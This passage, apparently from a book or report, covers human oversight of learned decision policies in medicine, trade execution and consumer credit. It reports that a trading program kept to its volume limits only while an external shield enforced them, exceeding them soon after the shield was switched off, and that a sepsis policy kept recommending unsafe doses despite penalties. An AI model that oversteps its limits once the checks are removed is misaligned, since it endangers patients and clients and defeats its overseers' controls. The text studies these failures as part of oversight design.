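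In general, let $p$ be the share of advice that is wrong, $c$ the share of wrong advice that doctors correct and $s$ the share of good advice that they spoil. Overriding reduces errors if

$$p(1-c)+(1-p)s<p\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad s<\frac{pc}{1-p}$$

In the example, the break-even point is 0.06/0.9, or 6.7%, so doctors can spoil up to one good recommendation in 15 before overriding does more harm than good. If the advice were wrong in only 1% of cases, the same doctors could spoil no more than 0.6% of the good recommendations. If it were wrong in 68% of cases, roughly the share that fell short of optimal in the 2026 experiment, overriding would do more good than harm even if they spoiled every good recommendation. The value of overriding therefore depends on the quality of the advice in the cases where doctors override it.

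Being better than the program alone is also a low standard. If doctors without the program made errors in 8% of cases, the 8.5% error rate of doctors and program together would be a reason not to install it.

The simulated ward does not supply values for $c$ and $s$. Doctors there stopped 29% of safe doses, but a doctor who stops a safe dose may give another safe one, and a doctor who stops an unsafe dose may still choose badly. Diagnoses are easier to check. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* (2026), clinicians initially disagreed with the AI in 499 assessments. They accepted its answer in 395 of these and were right in 95.9% of them. They rejected it in the other 104 and were right in 33. Rejecting the AI's answer therefore avoided 33 errors and introduced at most 71, though the exact number introduced is unknown because the AI may also have been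 wrong in some of those 71 assessments.

### Overrides as training data

A log of overrides can help developers improve a policy by showing where doctors often refuse its advice. The doctors' reasons may also reveal a measurement that the policy lacks. Zhao recommends recording how the system presented the advice, how long the doctor took to respond and whether anyone referred the decision to someone more senior.

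The ear study shows that developers should not assume the advice was wrong whenever a doctor overrode it. They also cannot judge overrides just by comparing outcomes. Suppose a program advises waiting before giving vasopressin to 1,000 patients, and 200 of them look worse at the bedside than in their records. Of these 200, 50% die if doctors wait and 40% die if they give the drug. Of the other 800, 10% die either way. Doctors override the advice for most of the 200 and a few of the others.

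| Patients | Advice followed | Advice overridden |
|---|---|---|
| Look worse at the bedside | 40 patients, 20 deaths | 160 patients, 64 deaths |
| Others | 760 patients, 76 deaths | 40 patients, 4 deaths |
| All | 800 patients, 12% died | 200 patients, 34% died |

The overrides saved 16 lives, but in the log they appear to increase deaths. If the developers retrain the policy without the bedside sign, it will recommend waiting even more strongly. Recording the sign would solve the problem, and so would randomising between treatments that the doctor has already accepted, as in the previous section.

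Retraining also becomes harder when doctors follow the program's advice, because overlap shrinks. The new data's behaviour policy is the joint policy $\pi_J$. An analyst who mistakes it for doctors' independent judgement will treat the program's past advice as evidence that the advice was right.

Doctors can make the same mistake. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) showed 105 physicians 60 fictitious patients. An AI had supposedly classed half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as less sensitive. But in both groups, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. Physicians treated 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56% of the others. At those rates, about 65% of the first group and 48% of the second would recover, so the outcomes seemed to confirm the false labels.

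Each physician saw only about three untreated patients in the "highly sensitive" group, too few for a useful comparison. On average, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness at 69.5 out of 100 for that group and 51 for the other, although the correct rating for both was 50. In a second experiment, the physicians did not notice that the drug had no effect.

### What a usable override needs

A doctor can use an override well only if they have time to check the advice, information from outside the system, the authority to refuse and a safe alternative, and face no penalty for disagreeing. Each of these conditions can fail through automation bias (accepting a machine's answer without looking for contrary evidence), alert fatigue (dismissing messages because there are too many) or loss of skill.

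| Requirement | Automation bias | Alert fatigue | Loss of skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Doctors may not use it | Alerts use it up | Checking takes longer |
| Independent information | Doctors may read it in the light of the advice | An important finding is easier to miss | Doctors may misread it |
| Authority | Doctors may defer anyway | Doctors may refuse good advice by habit | Doctors may doubt their own judgement |
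| Safe alternative | Doctors may not look for one | A quick dismissal may leave no plan | Doctors may no longer know one |
| No penalty | Having to justify only refusals favours acceptance | Every justification is another task | Doctors who never disagree lose practice |

Training alone does not prevent automation bias. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial in Pakistan with 44 physicians who had taken a 20-hour course on AI. They could choose to consult ChatGPT's suggestions on six cases. Diagnostic scores were 14 percentage points lower in the group whose suggestions contained deliberate errors in three of the cases than in the other group. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of physicians in both groups used the suggestions. The 14-point difference may not carry over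 to drug doses, since these physicians were diagnosing, but they had training, time and freedom to ignore the advice.

A warning about particular recommendations may work better than general training. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), 72 trained physicians worked on six cases using ChatGPT's advice, half of which contained errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy and a traffic light for each recommendation, based on ratings by three other language models, and scored 7.6 points higher. The traffic light depends on those models not making the same mistakes as ChatGPT.

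*Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support* (2026) lists alert fatigue as one reason acute-care staff fail to adopt such systems. Hourly advice for 20 patients means 480 recommendations a day. Physicians in the 2026 sepsis experiment typically took 106 seconds per case, and at that pace 480 decisions would take about 14 hours. People who get too many messages start to dismiss them, as a Citigroup trader dismissed a series of warnings in 2022.

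Evidence on loss of skill comes from colonoscopy. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) found that doctors at four Polish centres detected precancerous growths in 28.4% of unassisted examinations before the centres introduced AI and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so other changes may have contributed. If intensive-care doctors lose skill in the same way, they will come to correct a smaller share of wrong advice than they did in the trial that justified relying on them.

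Asking doctors to choose a dose before they see the advice, as in the simulated ward, addresses several of these problems. It keeps them in practice, gives them a judgement of their own to compare with the advice, and lets the hospital see what they would have done unaided. It also takes more time, so it is more practical for a few important decisions than for hourly ones.

### Offering several acceptable actions

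A program can also leave part of the decision open. If $Q(h,a)$ is the estimated value of treatment $a$ for a patient with history $h$, the program can offer every treatment whose value is close to the best:

$$A_\varepsilon(h)=\{a: Q(h,a)\ge \max_{a'}Q(h,a')-\varepsilon\}$$

The developers choose the margin $\varepsilon$ and should leave out treatments with too few examples in the records. The doctor can then use bedside findings to choose from the set, and needs to override only when every option looks wrong.

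In *Optimizing Loop Diuretic Treatment for Mortality Reduction in Patients With Acute Dyspnea*, Lee, Tang and colleagues (2025) trained a policy for deciding each day whether to give drugs that remove excess fluid. The policy left the decision to doctors in 36 of its 60 patient states, where the choice appeared to make little difference. It recommended doctors' usual choice in 22 states and a different choice in the other two. For hospital stays that included those two states, the estimated death rate fell from 3.8% to 2.2% under the policy.

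That estimate is retrospective, and a small estimated difference between treatments can reflect either confounding or true equivalence. Still, the design greatly reduces interruptions, since a hospital could limit advice to two states. A trial could also concentrate on patients in those states.

Experiments disagree about whether doctors choose better from several options. Altinger, Maher and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple Suggested Care Alternatives and Decision-Making of Primary Care Physicians*, gave 402 US physicians two written cases, each with an existing plan such as a repeat opioid prescription. The physicians chose an alternative to the plan in 44% of decisions when shown one and in 62% when shown two or more. Offering three or four alternatives had no more effect than offering two. The study did not involve AI, and it measured willingness to change plans, not benefit to patients.

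In the 2026 sepsis experiment, by contrast, physicians who saw two or three options did no better than those without advice, and some found opposing recommendations frustrating. The alternatives in Altinger's trial were all anti-inflammatory painkillers with similar risks and benefits, whereas the sepsis options could conflict. Lists probably work best when the options are close substitutes. When the options differ widely, it may be more useful to tell the doctor that the program is uncertain and suggest an examination that could show which option is right.

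### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the system's output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system safely. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system, such as a hospital, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

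Vinas and colleagues interpret the Act as forbidding AI to operate autonomously in healthcare, but Article 14 requires only that people can intervene, not that a person approve every output. It also sets no minimum review time and does not protect a doctor who disagrees. The trial in Pakistan suggests that awareness of automation bias will not be enough.

These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as The National Law Review reported that month. The first date applies to uses that the Act lists directly, such as credit scoring, and the second to AI in products already subject to EU safety law, such as medical devices. A system that recommends drug doses would normally fall under the second date.

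### FDA rules on decision support and updates

In the United States, some decision-support software does not count as a medical device, so the Food and Drug Administration does not review it before sale. To qualify for this exemption, the software must work with medical information rather than images or signals, and must support a health professional's decision. It must also let that professional independently review the basis for each recommendation instead of relying mainly on the software.

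The FDA revised its guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software*, in January 2026. So that users can independently review the software's recommendations, the agency expects a plain description of its inputs, methods, supporting data and limitations. The revision relaxed the treatment of software that gives a single recommendation, provided that only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Software for time-critical decisions is still regulated as a device, because the user may have no time to review its reasoning. Software that advises on vasopressors during septic shock would probably fall into this group and need authorisation.

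The condition requires only that doctors be able to review the basis for a recommendation. In the eye-tracking study, doctors had four kinds of explanation on the screen but paid little extra attention to them when the advice was unsafe. Software could meet the condition even if the review made no difference to patients.

A manufacturer normally needs new FDA authorisation to change a device significantly. The FDA can approve specified changes in advance through a predetermined change control plan, which describes the changes, how they will be made and tested, and their likely benefits and risks. With such a plan, a developer could periodically retrain a policy on new hospital data without applying each time.

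Such a plan should explain how the developer will handle the confounding described above if the policy learns from override logs. A test on similar logs would be biased in the same way. An updated policy may also change how doctors respond, so a plan that tests only the software's accuracy could miss a decline in the decisions that doctors and the software make together.

### Who answers for a missed error

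Critics argue that overrides can shift blame to clinicians without making patients safer. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for the position of a person who has little control over an automated system but takes the blame when it fails. In a 2022 paper, Ben Green examined 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms. He concluded that people generally cannot provide the oversight these policies require, and that the policies make faulty systems look acceptable.

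A doctor who receives 480 recommendations a day would be in this position. The hospital can ask why the doctor refused a good recommendation, and if the doctor accepts a bad one, the developer can point out that the doctor was free to refuse it. Neither has to show that anyone could have reviewed the advice properly.

This is a good reason not to treat the override as proof of safety, but a weak reason to remove it. Without the override, all 76 unsafe doses in the simulated ward would have reached the patient instead of about 13. In the complex sepsis cases, physicians who saw one recommendation made the best choice 56.3% of the time, compared with 31.8% if they had always followed it. Doctors can also examine the patient, which the program cannot do.

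It is fairer to measure how often doctors correct bad advice, and how often they change good advice for the worse, under a normal workload before relying on them as a safeguard. Doses also need a limit set outside the policy, so that a tired doctor is not the last protection against extreme ones. Developers and hospitals should answer for errors that a doctor could not reasonably have caught in the time available. If a hospital cannot give doctors enough time to check the advice, it should plan for wrong advice to reach patients.

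## Trade execution: learning from markets that react

A doctor can consider each recommended dose before giving it, but a trading program may send hundreds of orders in a day, so people set its limits and watch its results instead of approving each order. Trading also differs from medicine because other traders respond to the program's orders, so prices recorded without those orders are not the prices it would have paid.

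An investor who wants to buy a million shares will rarely find that many on offer at the best price. Buying them all at once uses up the cheapest offers and moves on to more expensive ones, so brokers split a large order into small ones and spread them over hours. Waiting is also risky, because the price may rise for unrelated reasons. Slippage is the difference between the expected price and the price achieved. In *Right Place, Right Time*, Olby, Bacalum and colleagues (2025) divide it into market impact, the price movement that the order causes, and market risk, the movement that would have happened anyway.

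Brokers measure slippage in basis points (hundredths of a percent) against a benchmark. One benchmark is the arrival price, the market price when the order began. Another is the volume-weighted average price (VWAP), the average price of all trades in the share while the order was being carried out, with larger trades counting for more.

### What RBC has disclosed about Aiden

In October 2020 the Royal Bank of Canada (RBC) launched Aiden, a deep reinforcement learning system that executes clients' orders in US and Canadian shares. The client chooses the share, the quantity, the time window and whether to buy or sell. At each step Aiden chooses how aggressively to trade. Its options range from trading immediately at the price on offer to doing nothing or withdrawing existing orders, according to *Aiden reinforcement learning for order execution*, a technical article from the bank's research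 lab, RBC Borealis. Another program turns Aiden's choice into limit orders, which set the worst price the client will accept.

Aiden's state consists of several hundred measurements of the market and of its own recent actions. In the slides *Reinforcement Learning*, Taylor, a former researcher at the lab, describes these inputs as core trade secrets that even the researchers knew only in part. Outsiders therefore cannot check them for errors such as the timing faults in the sepsis records. The reward is based on the difference between the price Aiden achieved and VWAP. RBC did not want an untrained program losing real money, so it trained Aiden in a simulator built from historical trading data, sometimes with several copies competing in the same market.

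The bank has published much less about what Aiden may not do. Aiden cannot switch from buying to selling, since the client's order fixes the direction. In the promotional article *RBC's Aiden VWAP*, RBC executive Hilton writes that it has discretion "within guardrails". RBC Borealis' *RBC Capital Markets announces the launch of Aiden Arrival* also uses the word "guardrails" when describing a second algorithm, introduced in 2022. Neither Hilton nor the technical article gives a maximum order size, a maximum share of trading volume or a loss at which Aiden stops.

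On supervision, Hilton mentions only that RBC's client-facing staff use a tool called Aiden Insights to explain the trading system's decisions to clients in real time. That doesn't show whether staff can stop a decision. Trading rules require firms to have limits and a way to intervene, so RBC presumably has both, but its public material gives no basis for judging them.

The performance claims have the least support. RBC's launch announcement, reprinted in Markets Media's *RBC Capital Markets Launches AI-powered Trading Platform* (2020), says Aiden achieved significantly lower slippage against VWAP "under a standardized evaluation framework used to eliminate bias". The announcement omits the size of the reduction, the number of orders and the algorithm RBC compared it with. The framework may well have been sound, but nobody outside the bank can verify that without these details.

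RBC also advertises, in RBC Borealis' *About Aiden*, that Aiden learns from its experiences in the market. This could mean that the bank retrains Aiden on live trades, or only that Aiden takes account of what has happened so far in an order. The technical article describes a network with a memory, which would do the latter without retraining. The difference matters because retraining on live trades would change the policy, so earlier evaluations would no longer apply to the policy in use.

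### What a replay leaves out

If the policy buys 10,000 shares at 10:00 in a backtest, the recorded price at 10:01 does not reflect that purchase. A small investor can ignore the price movement that a purchase would cause, but an execution algorithm is supposed to control that movement, and a replay of recorded prices leaves it out.

Researchers have a good rule of thumb for the size of that effect. Maitrier, Loeper and colleagues (2025), in *The "double" square-root law*, write it as

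$$I=Y\sigma\sqrt{\frac{Q}{V}}$$

where $I$ is the average price movement between the start and end of the order, $\sigma$ is the share's daily volatility, $Q$ is the size of the order, $V$ is the day's trading volume and $Y$ is a constant close to 1.

With $Y$ set to 1, a buy order for 10% of daily volume in a share with 2% daily volatility moves the price by 2% × √0.1, or about 63 basis points. The investor's average extra cost is lower because the first shares cost less than the last. If the price follows the same square-root curve while the order is being filled, the average extra cost is two-thirds of the final movement, or about 42 basis points, which is $42,000 on a $10 million order.

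A simple replay might charge only half the gap between the buying and selling prices, which is $1,000 on a $10 million order if the gap is 2 basis points. Because it charges the same rate however large or sudden the order is, a policy trained on it could learn to wait for a dip and then buy everything at once. In a live market, this is usually among the most expensive ways to trade.

Even in live trading, measuring slippage against VWAP can hide an order's price impact, because an order that pushes up the price for everyone also raises the benchmark. If an investor pays 42 basis points too much and everyone else pays the same inflated prices, the investor's slippage against VWAP is zero. Aiden's original reward therefore does not fully penalise the impact Aiden causes. Aiden Arrival is measured against the arrival price, which the order cannot change.

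### Conditions on the square-root rule

The rule describes an average over many orders. A single order's impact is hard to see in a stock that moves 2% a day for other reasons. The rule also uses volatility and volume on the day of the trade, which a trader has to forecast. Maitrier and colleagues add that the order must not make up too much of the trading while it is being executed. In their data from the Tokyo Stock Exchange, most orders were between 0.1% and 1% of daily volume and orders of 10% were fairly rare, so the example is near the edge of the range where the rule has been tested.

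The square-root exponent is well established, at least in Tokyo. Sato and Kanazawa (2024), in *Does the square-root price impact law belong to the strict universal scalings?*, measured the exponent separately for 2,299 sets of stock data. The average was 0.489, or 0.500 after they corrected a small bias in the method. The constant $Y$ is less certain. It averaged 0.842 across stocks, which would lower the 63 basis points to 53, and 1.50 across individual traders, which would raise it to 95.

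The records could also be confounded. Traders buy when they expect a price to rise, so prices might rise after large purchases even if the purchases had no effect. Maitrier and colleagues tested this by shuffling the traders' identities and assembling artificial large orders from unrelated small ones. These had the same average impact as the real ones, which suggests that a trade moves the price regardless of what the trader knew. The test is persuasive but not conclusive, because news that made many traders buy at once would affect real and artificial orders alike.

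Under this rule, impact depends, to a first approximation, on how much an investor trades and not on the schedule. If that held exactly, an execution algorithm could not reduce impact through better scheduling. It could save money only in other ways, such as predicting prices or paying less of the gap between buying and selling prices. If a study reports that better timing greatly reduced impact, its model of impact therefore needs close scrutiny.

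### Simulators that respond

A reactive simulator replaces the recording with artificial traders who respond to the policy's orders. Olby and colleagues, who work for the simulator company Simudyne, used a simulator with market makers, trend followers and others who buy or sell at random. They adjusted it to match Hang Seng Index futures in Hong Kong on 11 September 2023, trained policies in it, and tested them on a version adjusted to match the following day. Each policy had to sell 5,000 units in 1,000 orders. It chose only a timetable with one or two peaks of activity, and did not respond to the market during the day.

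The team ran each simulated day twice with the same random numbers, once with the policy's orders and once without. The difference between the two price paths is the market impact. Real market records cannot provide this comparison because each day happens only once. The table shows two of the six learned timetables and two standard ones. Lower numbers are better, and a negative number means prices moved in the seller's favour.

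| Timetable | Market movement | Market impact | Total slippage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even pace all day | −8.47 | 42.57 | 34.09 |
| In line with usual volume | −5.33 | 40.90 | 35.58 |
| Learned, to reduce slippage | −28.75 | 48.54 | 19.79 |
| Learned, to reduce impact | −6.84 | 31.44 | 24.60 |

The timetable with the lowest slippage had a higher impact than either standard one. Its whole advantage came from price movements that would have happened without it, and with a single test day and ten simulated runs, that advantage could be luck. The timetable trained to reduce impact cut it by about a quarter, mainly by selling during the busy period after lunch. This result is more relevant, but it depends on the team's formula for how prices respond to an imbalance between buying and selling.

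In *Safe and Compliant Cross-Market Trade Execution via Constrained RL and Zero-Knowledge Audits*, Borjigin and He (2025) trained a program to sell 100,000 shares in a day across two simulated exchanges. A separate module, which they call a shield, enforced trading limits by checking each decision before it reached the market. The shield cut the quantity if the program tried to sell more than 10% of a minute's volume on an exchange, and raised the price if it was too low. A rule against trading with oneself never applied because the program only sold. They trained the program on 4,000 simulated days and tested it on 100 new ones.

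| Strategy | Average cost (basis points) | Variation between days | Highest share of a minute's volume | Breaches per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned, with shield | 2.15 | 1.8 | 9.8% | 0 |
| Learned, without shield | 2.05 | 2.5 | 15.3% | 1.7 |
| In line with usual volume | 2.45 | 1.6 | 10.0% | 0 |
| Even pace | 2.80 | 1.1 | 10.0% | 0 |

The limits cost 0.1 basis points on average, a difference that was not statistically significant, and made results steadier. In a thinner market, with half as many market makers and random traders, they again cost about 0.1 basis points. Tightening the cap to 5% raised the program's cost much more, to about 3.5 basis points, while loosening it from 10% to 50% saved only 0.3.

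The shield corrected every order that would have broken a limit, so its design guaranteed that there would be no breaches. In a more informative test, Borjigin and He switched the shield off partway through a day. Although the program had been penalised during training for attempting breaches, it soon sold about 20% of a minute's volume. Its compliance had depended on the shield. The sepsis policy similarly kept recommending unsafe doses despite a penalty.

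The shield also has a weakness in that it calculates the cap from recent volume, since nobody knows how much will trade in the coming minute. If 10,000 shares traded in the last minute, the program may sell 1,000, but those will make up 25% of the total if only 4,000 trade in the next. Borjigin and He did not test what happens when the cap makes it impossible to finish an order. They suggest an emergency override that needs a person's approval.

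They also propose giving regulators a cryptographic proof that every trade stayed within the limits, without revealing the trades. They mocked up this step and generated no real proofs. If the logs were accurate, such a proof would show that the program followed its rules, but not that it traded well.

The costs in this simulator look too low for a typical share. The program could finish under a 10% cap but struggled under a 5% one, which suggests that the order was 5% to 10% of the day's volume. For a share with 2% daily volatility, the square-root rule gives an average cost of 30 to 42 basis points for such an order. Costs of 2 or 3 basis points imply either a very calm share or a simulated market that reacts too weakly. In the second case, the finding that limits cost almost nothing may not carry over to live trading.

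A newer study, *Diverse Approaches to Optimal Execution Schedule Generation* (2026), used a simulator based on data from more than 400 US shares. Over 4,900 simulated orders worth $21 billion, its best learned policy had an average slippage of 2.13 basis points against the arrival price, compared with 5.23 for a VWAP strategy, which would save about $6.5 million. The impact model behind these figures explained little more than 2% of the variation in prices on new data. A low figure is normal because most price movements are unrelated to any one order, and the model could still be right on average. But the study also treats the policy's success as evidence that the simulator is realistic, even though a policy that exploited the simulator's mistakes would score just as well.

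A simulator can match every recorded statistic and still respond wrongly to a large new order. Olby and colleagues adjusted their simulator until features such as the rate of orders and the size of price changes resembled those of the real day. Two simulators could pass that test equally well but predict different outcomes after someone sells 5,000 units, just as the two fitted models in the drug example gave different predictions for an untried policy. Simulators are good for rejecting policies that fail even under favourable assumptions and for testing a shield, but they cannot establish how much a policy will save in real trading.

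### Randomising real orders

A broker can compare a new execution algorithm with the old one by assigning clients' orders to them at random. Otherwise, traders might send the easy orders to one and the difficult orders to the other, which would confound the comparison.

The main difficulty is noise. In a share that moves 2% a day, luck might add or subtract around 100 basis points on an order that takes most of the day. A broker would need about 16,000 orders for each algorithm to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 3.1 basis points, the advantage found in the 2026 simulator study. Measuring against VWAP removes most of the market movement. If that cut the noise to 20 basis points, about 650 orders each would be enough, but VWAP also hides some of the order's own impact on the price. A broker might reasonably use VWAP for quick checks and the arrival price for the final decision.

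Orders can also interfere with one another. If both algorithms are buying the same share, the more aggressive one raises the price for the more patient one and so looks better by comparison. Assigning all orders in a share to one algorithm for the day would largely prevent this. Some interference may still carry over from one day to the next, since Maitrier and colleagues found that the impact of an order fades gradually.

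Aiden may already produce useful experimental data. According to RBC Borealis, it calculates a probability for each level of aggressiveness and picks a level at random using those probabilities. If the live system does this and RBC stores the probabilities, analysts could estimate the effect of individual choices the same way as for the tooth-brushing prompts. They would still need enough examples of each choice, and a trained policy may almost never make some choices.

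Another approach is to start with small orders and increase their size. The CFA Institute describes a similar sequence for investment firms, in which a system learns from records, then trades in a simulator, then trades live. Starting small limits the damage from a bad policy, but small orders reveal little about large ones. Under the square-root rule, an order for 0.1% of daily volume moves the price by about 6 basis points in the earlier example, and an order 100 times as large moves it by 63. Assuming the same impact at any size would give 6 for the larger order, and assuming impact proportional to size would give 632. The broker therefore relies on a model for each increase until it has tried orders of that size.

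These methods work best together. A simulator can cheaply weed out bad candidates, and small live orders can expose practical faults. Randomly assigning orders to the algorithms at each order size can then measure the savings, and only this method gives a fair estimate of the difference between the algorithms.

### The best of many worthless strategies

Cheap simulations and backtests make it easy to try too many ideas. Suppose a firm tests strategies that have no real skill, so each has an expected return of zero, with yearly results that vary by a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. In a one-year backtest, the best of ten such strategies will show a profit of about 15% on average. The best of 100 will show 25%, and the best of 1,000 will show 32%. All of them can expect to earn nothing the following year. Even a ten-year backtest would leave the best of 1,000 with an apparent profit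 of 10% a year. (These figures assume that the strategies' results are independent. Similar strategies would produce a smaller illusion.)

The same thing happens with execution. If a team tests 100 versions of an algorithm that are no better than the current one, each on 1,000 orders with 100 basis points of noise per order, the best version will appear to save about 8 basis points by chance. That is more than twice the advantage in the 2026 simulator study.

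The usual protection is to set some data aside and test only the final choice on it. This works only once, because if the choice fails and the team tries another, the reserved data become part of the search. A firm should record every version it tried, including changes to the reward and the random starting point, so that a reviewer can see how many versions the winner was chosen from. Generating more simulated days reduces the role of luck, but the winner may then be the version that best exploits the simulator's errors.

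### JPMorgan's simpler models

Unlike RBC, JPMorgan phased out a deep neural network that had helped its currency algorithms place orders with less market impact, according to *JP Morgan pulls plug on deep learning model for FX algos*, a report by the trade publication Risk.net. The bank cited the model's complexity and problems with interpreting data, and moved to simpler models that were easier to explain to clients.

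The withdrawal is weak evidence about how well learned policies trade, because the report does not describe the network as reinforcement learning and the stated reasons do not include poor performance. The withdrawal does show that a bank may give up a complex model because clients and staff cannot understand it. *RBC eyes AI to bolster FX and rates algos*, also from Risk.net, reports that RBC planned to extend Aiden from shares to currencies and interest rates.

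### The 2026 industry review

The Financial Markets Standards Board (FMSB), a standards body run by market participants, reviewed the use of AI in trading in February 2026. Based on discussions with FMSB members, *AI in Trading* (2026) reports that AI most commonly supplies inputs, such as price or volume forecasts, to a larger system in which conventional code decides what to trade. The review found no systems that trade without human supervision, and it gives no figures for how many firms use reinforcement learning. Aiden controls trading more directly than the typical system does, because it chooses how aggressively to trade.

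FMSB concludes that existing controls outside the AI, such as price limits, maximum order sizes and position caps, manage many of the risks. It sees no clear need for separate AI rules at present, but warns that particular safeguards could prove inadequate for new uses. As models become harder to explain, it recommends paying more attention to what they do than to why, and it wants a named person to be accountable for each one.

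The argument for limits outside the model is sound, and Borjigin and He's experiment supports it. The broader reassurance deserves more caution, because it comes from firms that use these systems and would have to comply with any new rules. Limits on individual orders also do not catch every failure. In one of FMSB's own hypothetical cases, a learning program buys, the price rises, and the program treats the rise as a signal to buy faster. Each order could be within its limits while together they drive the price away from its proper level.

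A program trained on a replay of recorded data never sees its own orders raise the price, so it may learn that every rise carries information. It could then misread the rises it causes in live trading. Aiden's inputs include its own recent actions, which could help it distinguish these rises from others if the simulator it trained in reacts realistically.

### Cheaper experiments and a changing market

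Testing is easier in finance than in medicine. A poor execution choice usually costs a few basis points, the result is known within hours, and a large broker handles enough orders for a proper comparison. Random assignment is also easy to justify while nobody knows which algorithm is better. The broker could keep 10% of orders on the old algorithm permanently as a check, whereas a hospital could not permanently withhold a better drug from 10% of its patients. If the new algorithm saves 3 basis points, the check would cost clients an average of 0.3 basis points.

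A permanent check is more necessary in finance than in medicine. Medical practice also changes, but a patient's body does not learn to anticipate a dosing policy, whereas other traders adapt to a trading policy. Maitrier and colleagues suggest that traders with large orders wait longer between trades so that market makers do not detect them. Competitors can trade ahead of a policy with a recognisable pattern, and Borjigin and He raise the possibility that others could exploit a program known never to exceed 10% of volume. A successful policy can therefore weaken the market conditions it depends on.

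Even when experiments are cheap and the average results are good, a broker still needs limits on the size of each order and the loss it can cause. A randomized comparison measures average cost and can easily miss a rare fault. If an algorithm malfunctions once in 50,000 orders, a trial that gives it 16,000 orders has a 73% chance of never encountering the problem.

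## Consumer credit: outcomes seen only for approved borrowers

A lender observes repayment only for the applicants it approves, which statisticians call the selective labels problem. Hospital records, by contrast, contain outcomes for patients who did not receive a drug. Even for approved borrowers, a lender may wait a year or more to find out whether they repay, whereas a broker learns what an order cost within hours.

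*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) describes the cycle. The lender scores each applicant with a model, approves those at or above a cutoff, and observes repayment only for approved applicants. If the lender retrains the model on those loans, the new model learns only from applicants the old one approved.

### What a score cutoff hides

*Hidden Tails* (2026) examines 390,644 applications made in 2012 to LendingClub, a US online lender. LendingClub issued 53,367 loans, of which 8,644 (16%) ended in default, and rejected the other applications. In 180,903 applications the credit score was below 660, and none of these led to a loan. Overlap therefore fails below 660, and reweighting the issued loans cannot show how those applicants would have repaid. If LendingClub had approved everyone, the default rate could have been anywhere from 2% to 89%.

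A strict cutoff on the recorded score has the advantage that no hidden factor can influence approval, so the only problem is the lack of overlap. Loan officers who make exceptions create some overlap but also bring back confounding. Suppose they approve 200 of 2,000 low-scoring applicants because those 200 can show they have just started a steady job, which the records omit. If 10% of the 200 default, reweighting gives an estimated default rate of 10% for the whole group. If 35% of the others would have defaulted, the true rate would be 32.5%.

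*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) reaches the same conclusion in general terms. When decision-makers see information that the records lack, the data support only a range of answers. The paper gets a single answer only by assuming overlap and no unmeasured confounding.

Poor records can make comparisons between approved and rejected applicants less reliable. LendingClub's file of rejected applications gives the amount requested, while its loan file may give a smaller amount set by the credit department. The rejection file records the month of application, and the loan file records the month of funding. A model trained on both files could treat these differences in recording as differences between applicants.

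### Approving some rejected applicants at random

The direct remedy is to lend to a few people below the cutoff, chosen at random. If a lender rejects 10,000 applicants and approves 2% of them this way, it gets 200 outcomes, each standing for 50 people. Suppose 60 of the 200 default. The estimated default rate is 30%, with a 95% margin of error of

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.3\times0.7}{200}}\approx 0.06$$

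or about 6 percentage points either way. No model of the rejected applicants is necessary, because chance alone decided who got a loan, as with the randomised prompts in health apps.

Whether that is precise enough depends on the decision. If a repaid loan earns $600 and a default loses $2,400, the lender breaks even at a default rate of 20%. The whole interval, from 24% to 36%, is above 20%, so approving everyone would lose money. The test loses $144,000 on defaults and earns $84,000 on repaid loans, for a net cost of $60,000.

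The lender is more likely to want to lower its cutoff slightly than to abolish it. Suppose 2,000 of the 10,000 applicants were just below the cutoff. They would supply about 40 of the 200 outcomes, and if five of those 40 borrowers defaulted, the estimated default rate would be 12.5%, with a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. That interval includes the break-even rate, so the test would not show whether lending to applicants just below the cutoff is profitable, which is the most useful thing for the lender to know.

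A better test would approve 10% of these 2,000 and 0.5% of the other 8,000. The lender would then have 200 outcomes near the cutoff, reducing the margin of error there to about 5 points, enough to show that lending to this group is profitable. At the same default rates, this larger test would earn about $28,000 instead of losing $60,000. But the margin of error for all 10,000 would rise to about 12 points, because only 40 loans would represent the 8,000 people furthest below the cutoff. The lender needs to record both approval probabilities, since each outcome has a weight of 10 in the group near the cutoff and 200 in the other group.

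*Reinforcement Learning in Credit Scoring and Underwriting* (2022) treats approval as a bandit problem, in which a program learns from the results of its own decisions. Approving some uncertain applicants is therefore useful because it shows whether they repay. This approach can lower the cost of learning, but evaluating another policy later still requires every applicant to have some chance of approval.

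The first test harms borrowers as well as the lender. Sixty people default on loans they would not otherwise have had, and may face debt collectors and a damaged credit record. They asked for the money, but the lender had reason to think many of them would struggle to repay it. Smaller loans would limit the harm, but repayment of a $500 loan is weaker evidence of whether someone would repay $5,000.

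Randomising also means that two people with identical applications can get different answers. This seems unfair to the one refused, but without the test the lender would refuse both and never learn whether the cutoff was a mistake. A small test seems easiest to justify just below the cutoff, where the lender is least sure that refusal is right, and hardest for people who would very probably default.

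A test may also be the only way to learn whether the cutoff treats groups fairly. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) points out that a lender can compare approval rates between groups without knowing who repays, but that measures based on repayment miss any disparity among the people it rejected. Loan records would not show, for example, that one group had more rejected applicants who would have repaid. Even 200 random approvals give only a rough answer. If 50 of them went to one group and 30% of those defaulted, the margin of error on that default rate would be about 13 percentage points.

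### Reject inference

Most lenders prefer to estimate the missing outcomes statistically, which is called reject inference. The methods need different assumptions.

| Method | How it fills the gap | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Extrapolation | Extends the pattern among approved borrowers to lower scores | The pattern continues below the cutoff |
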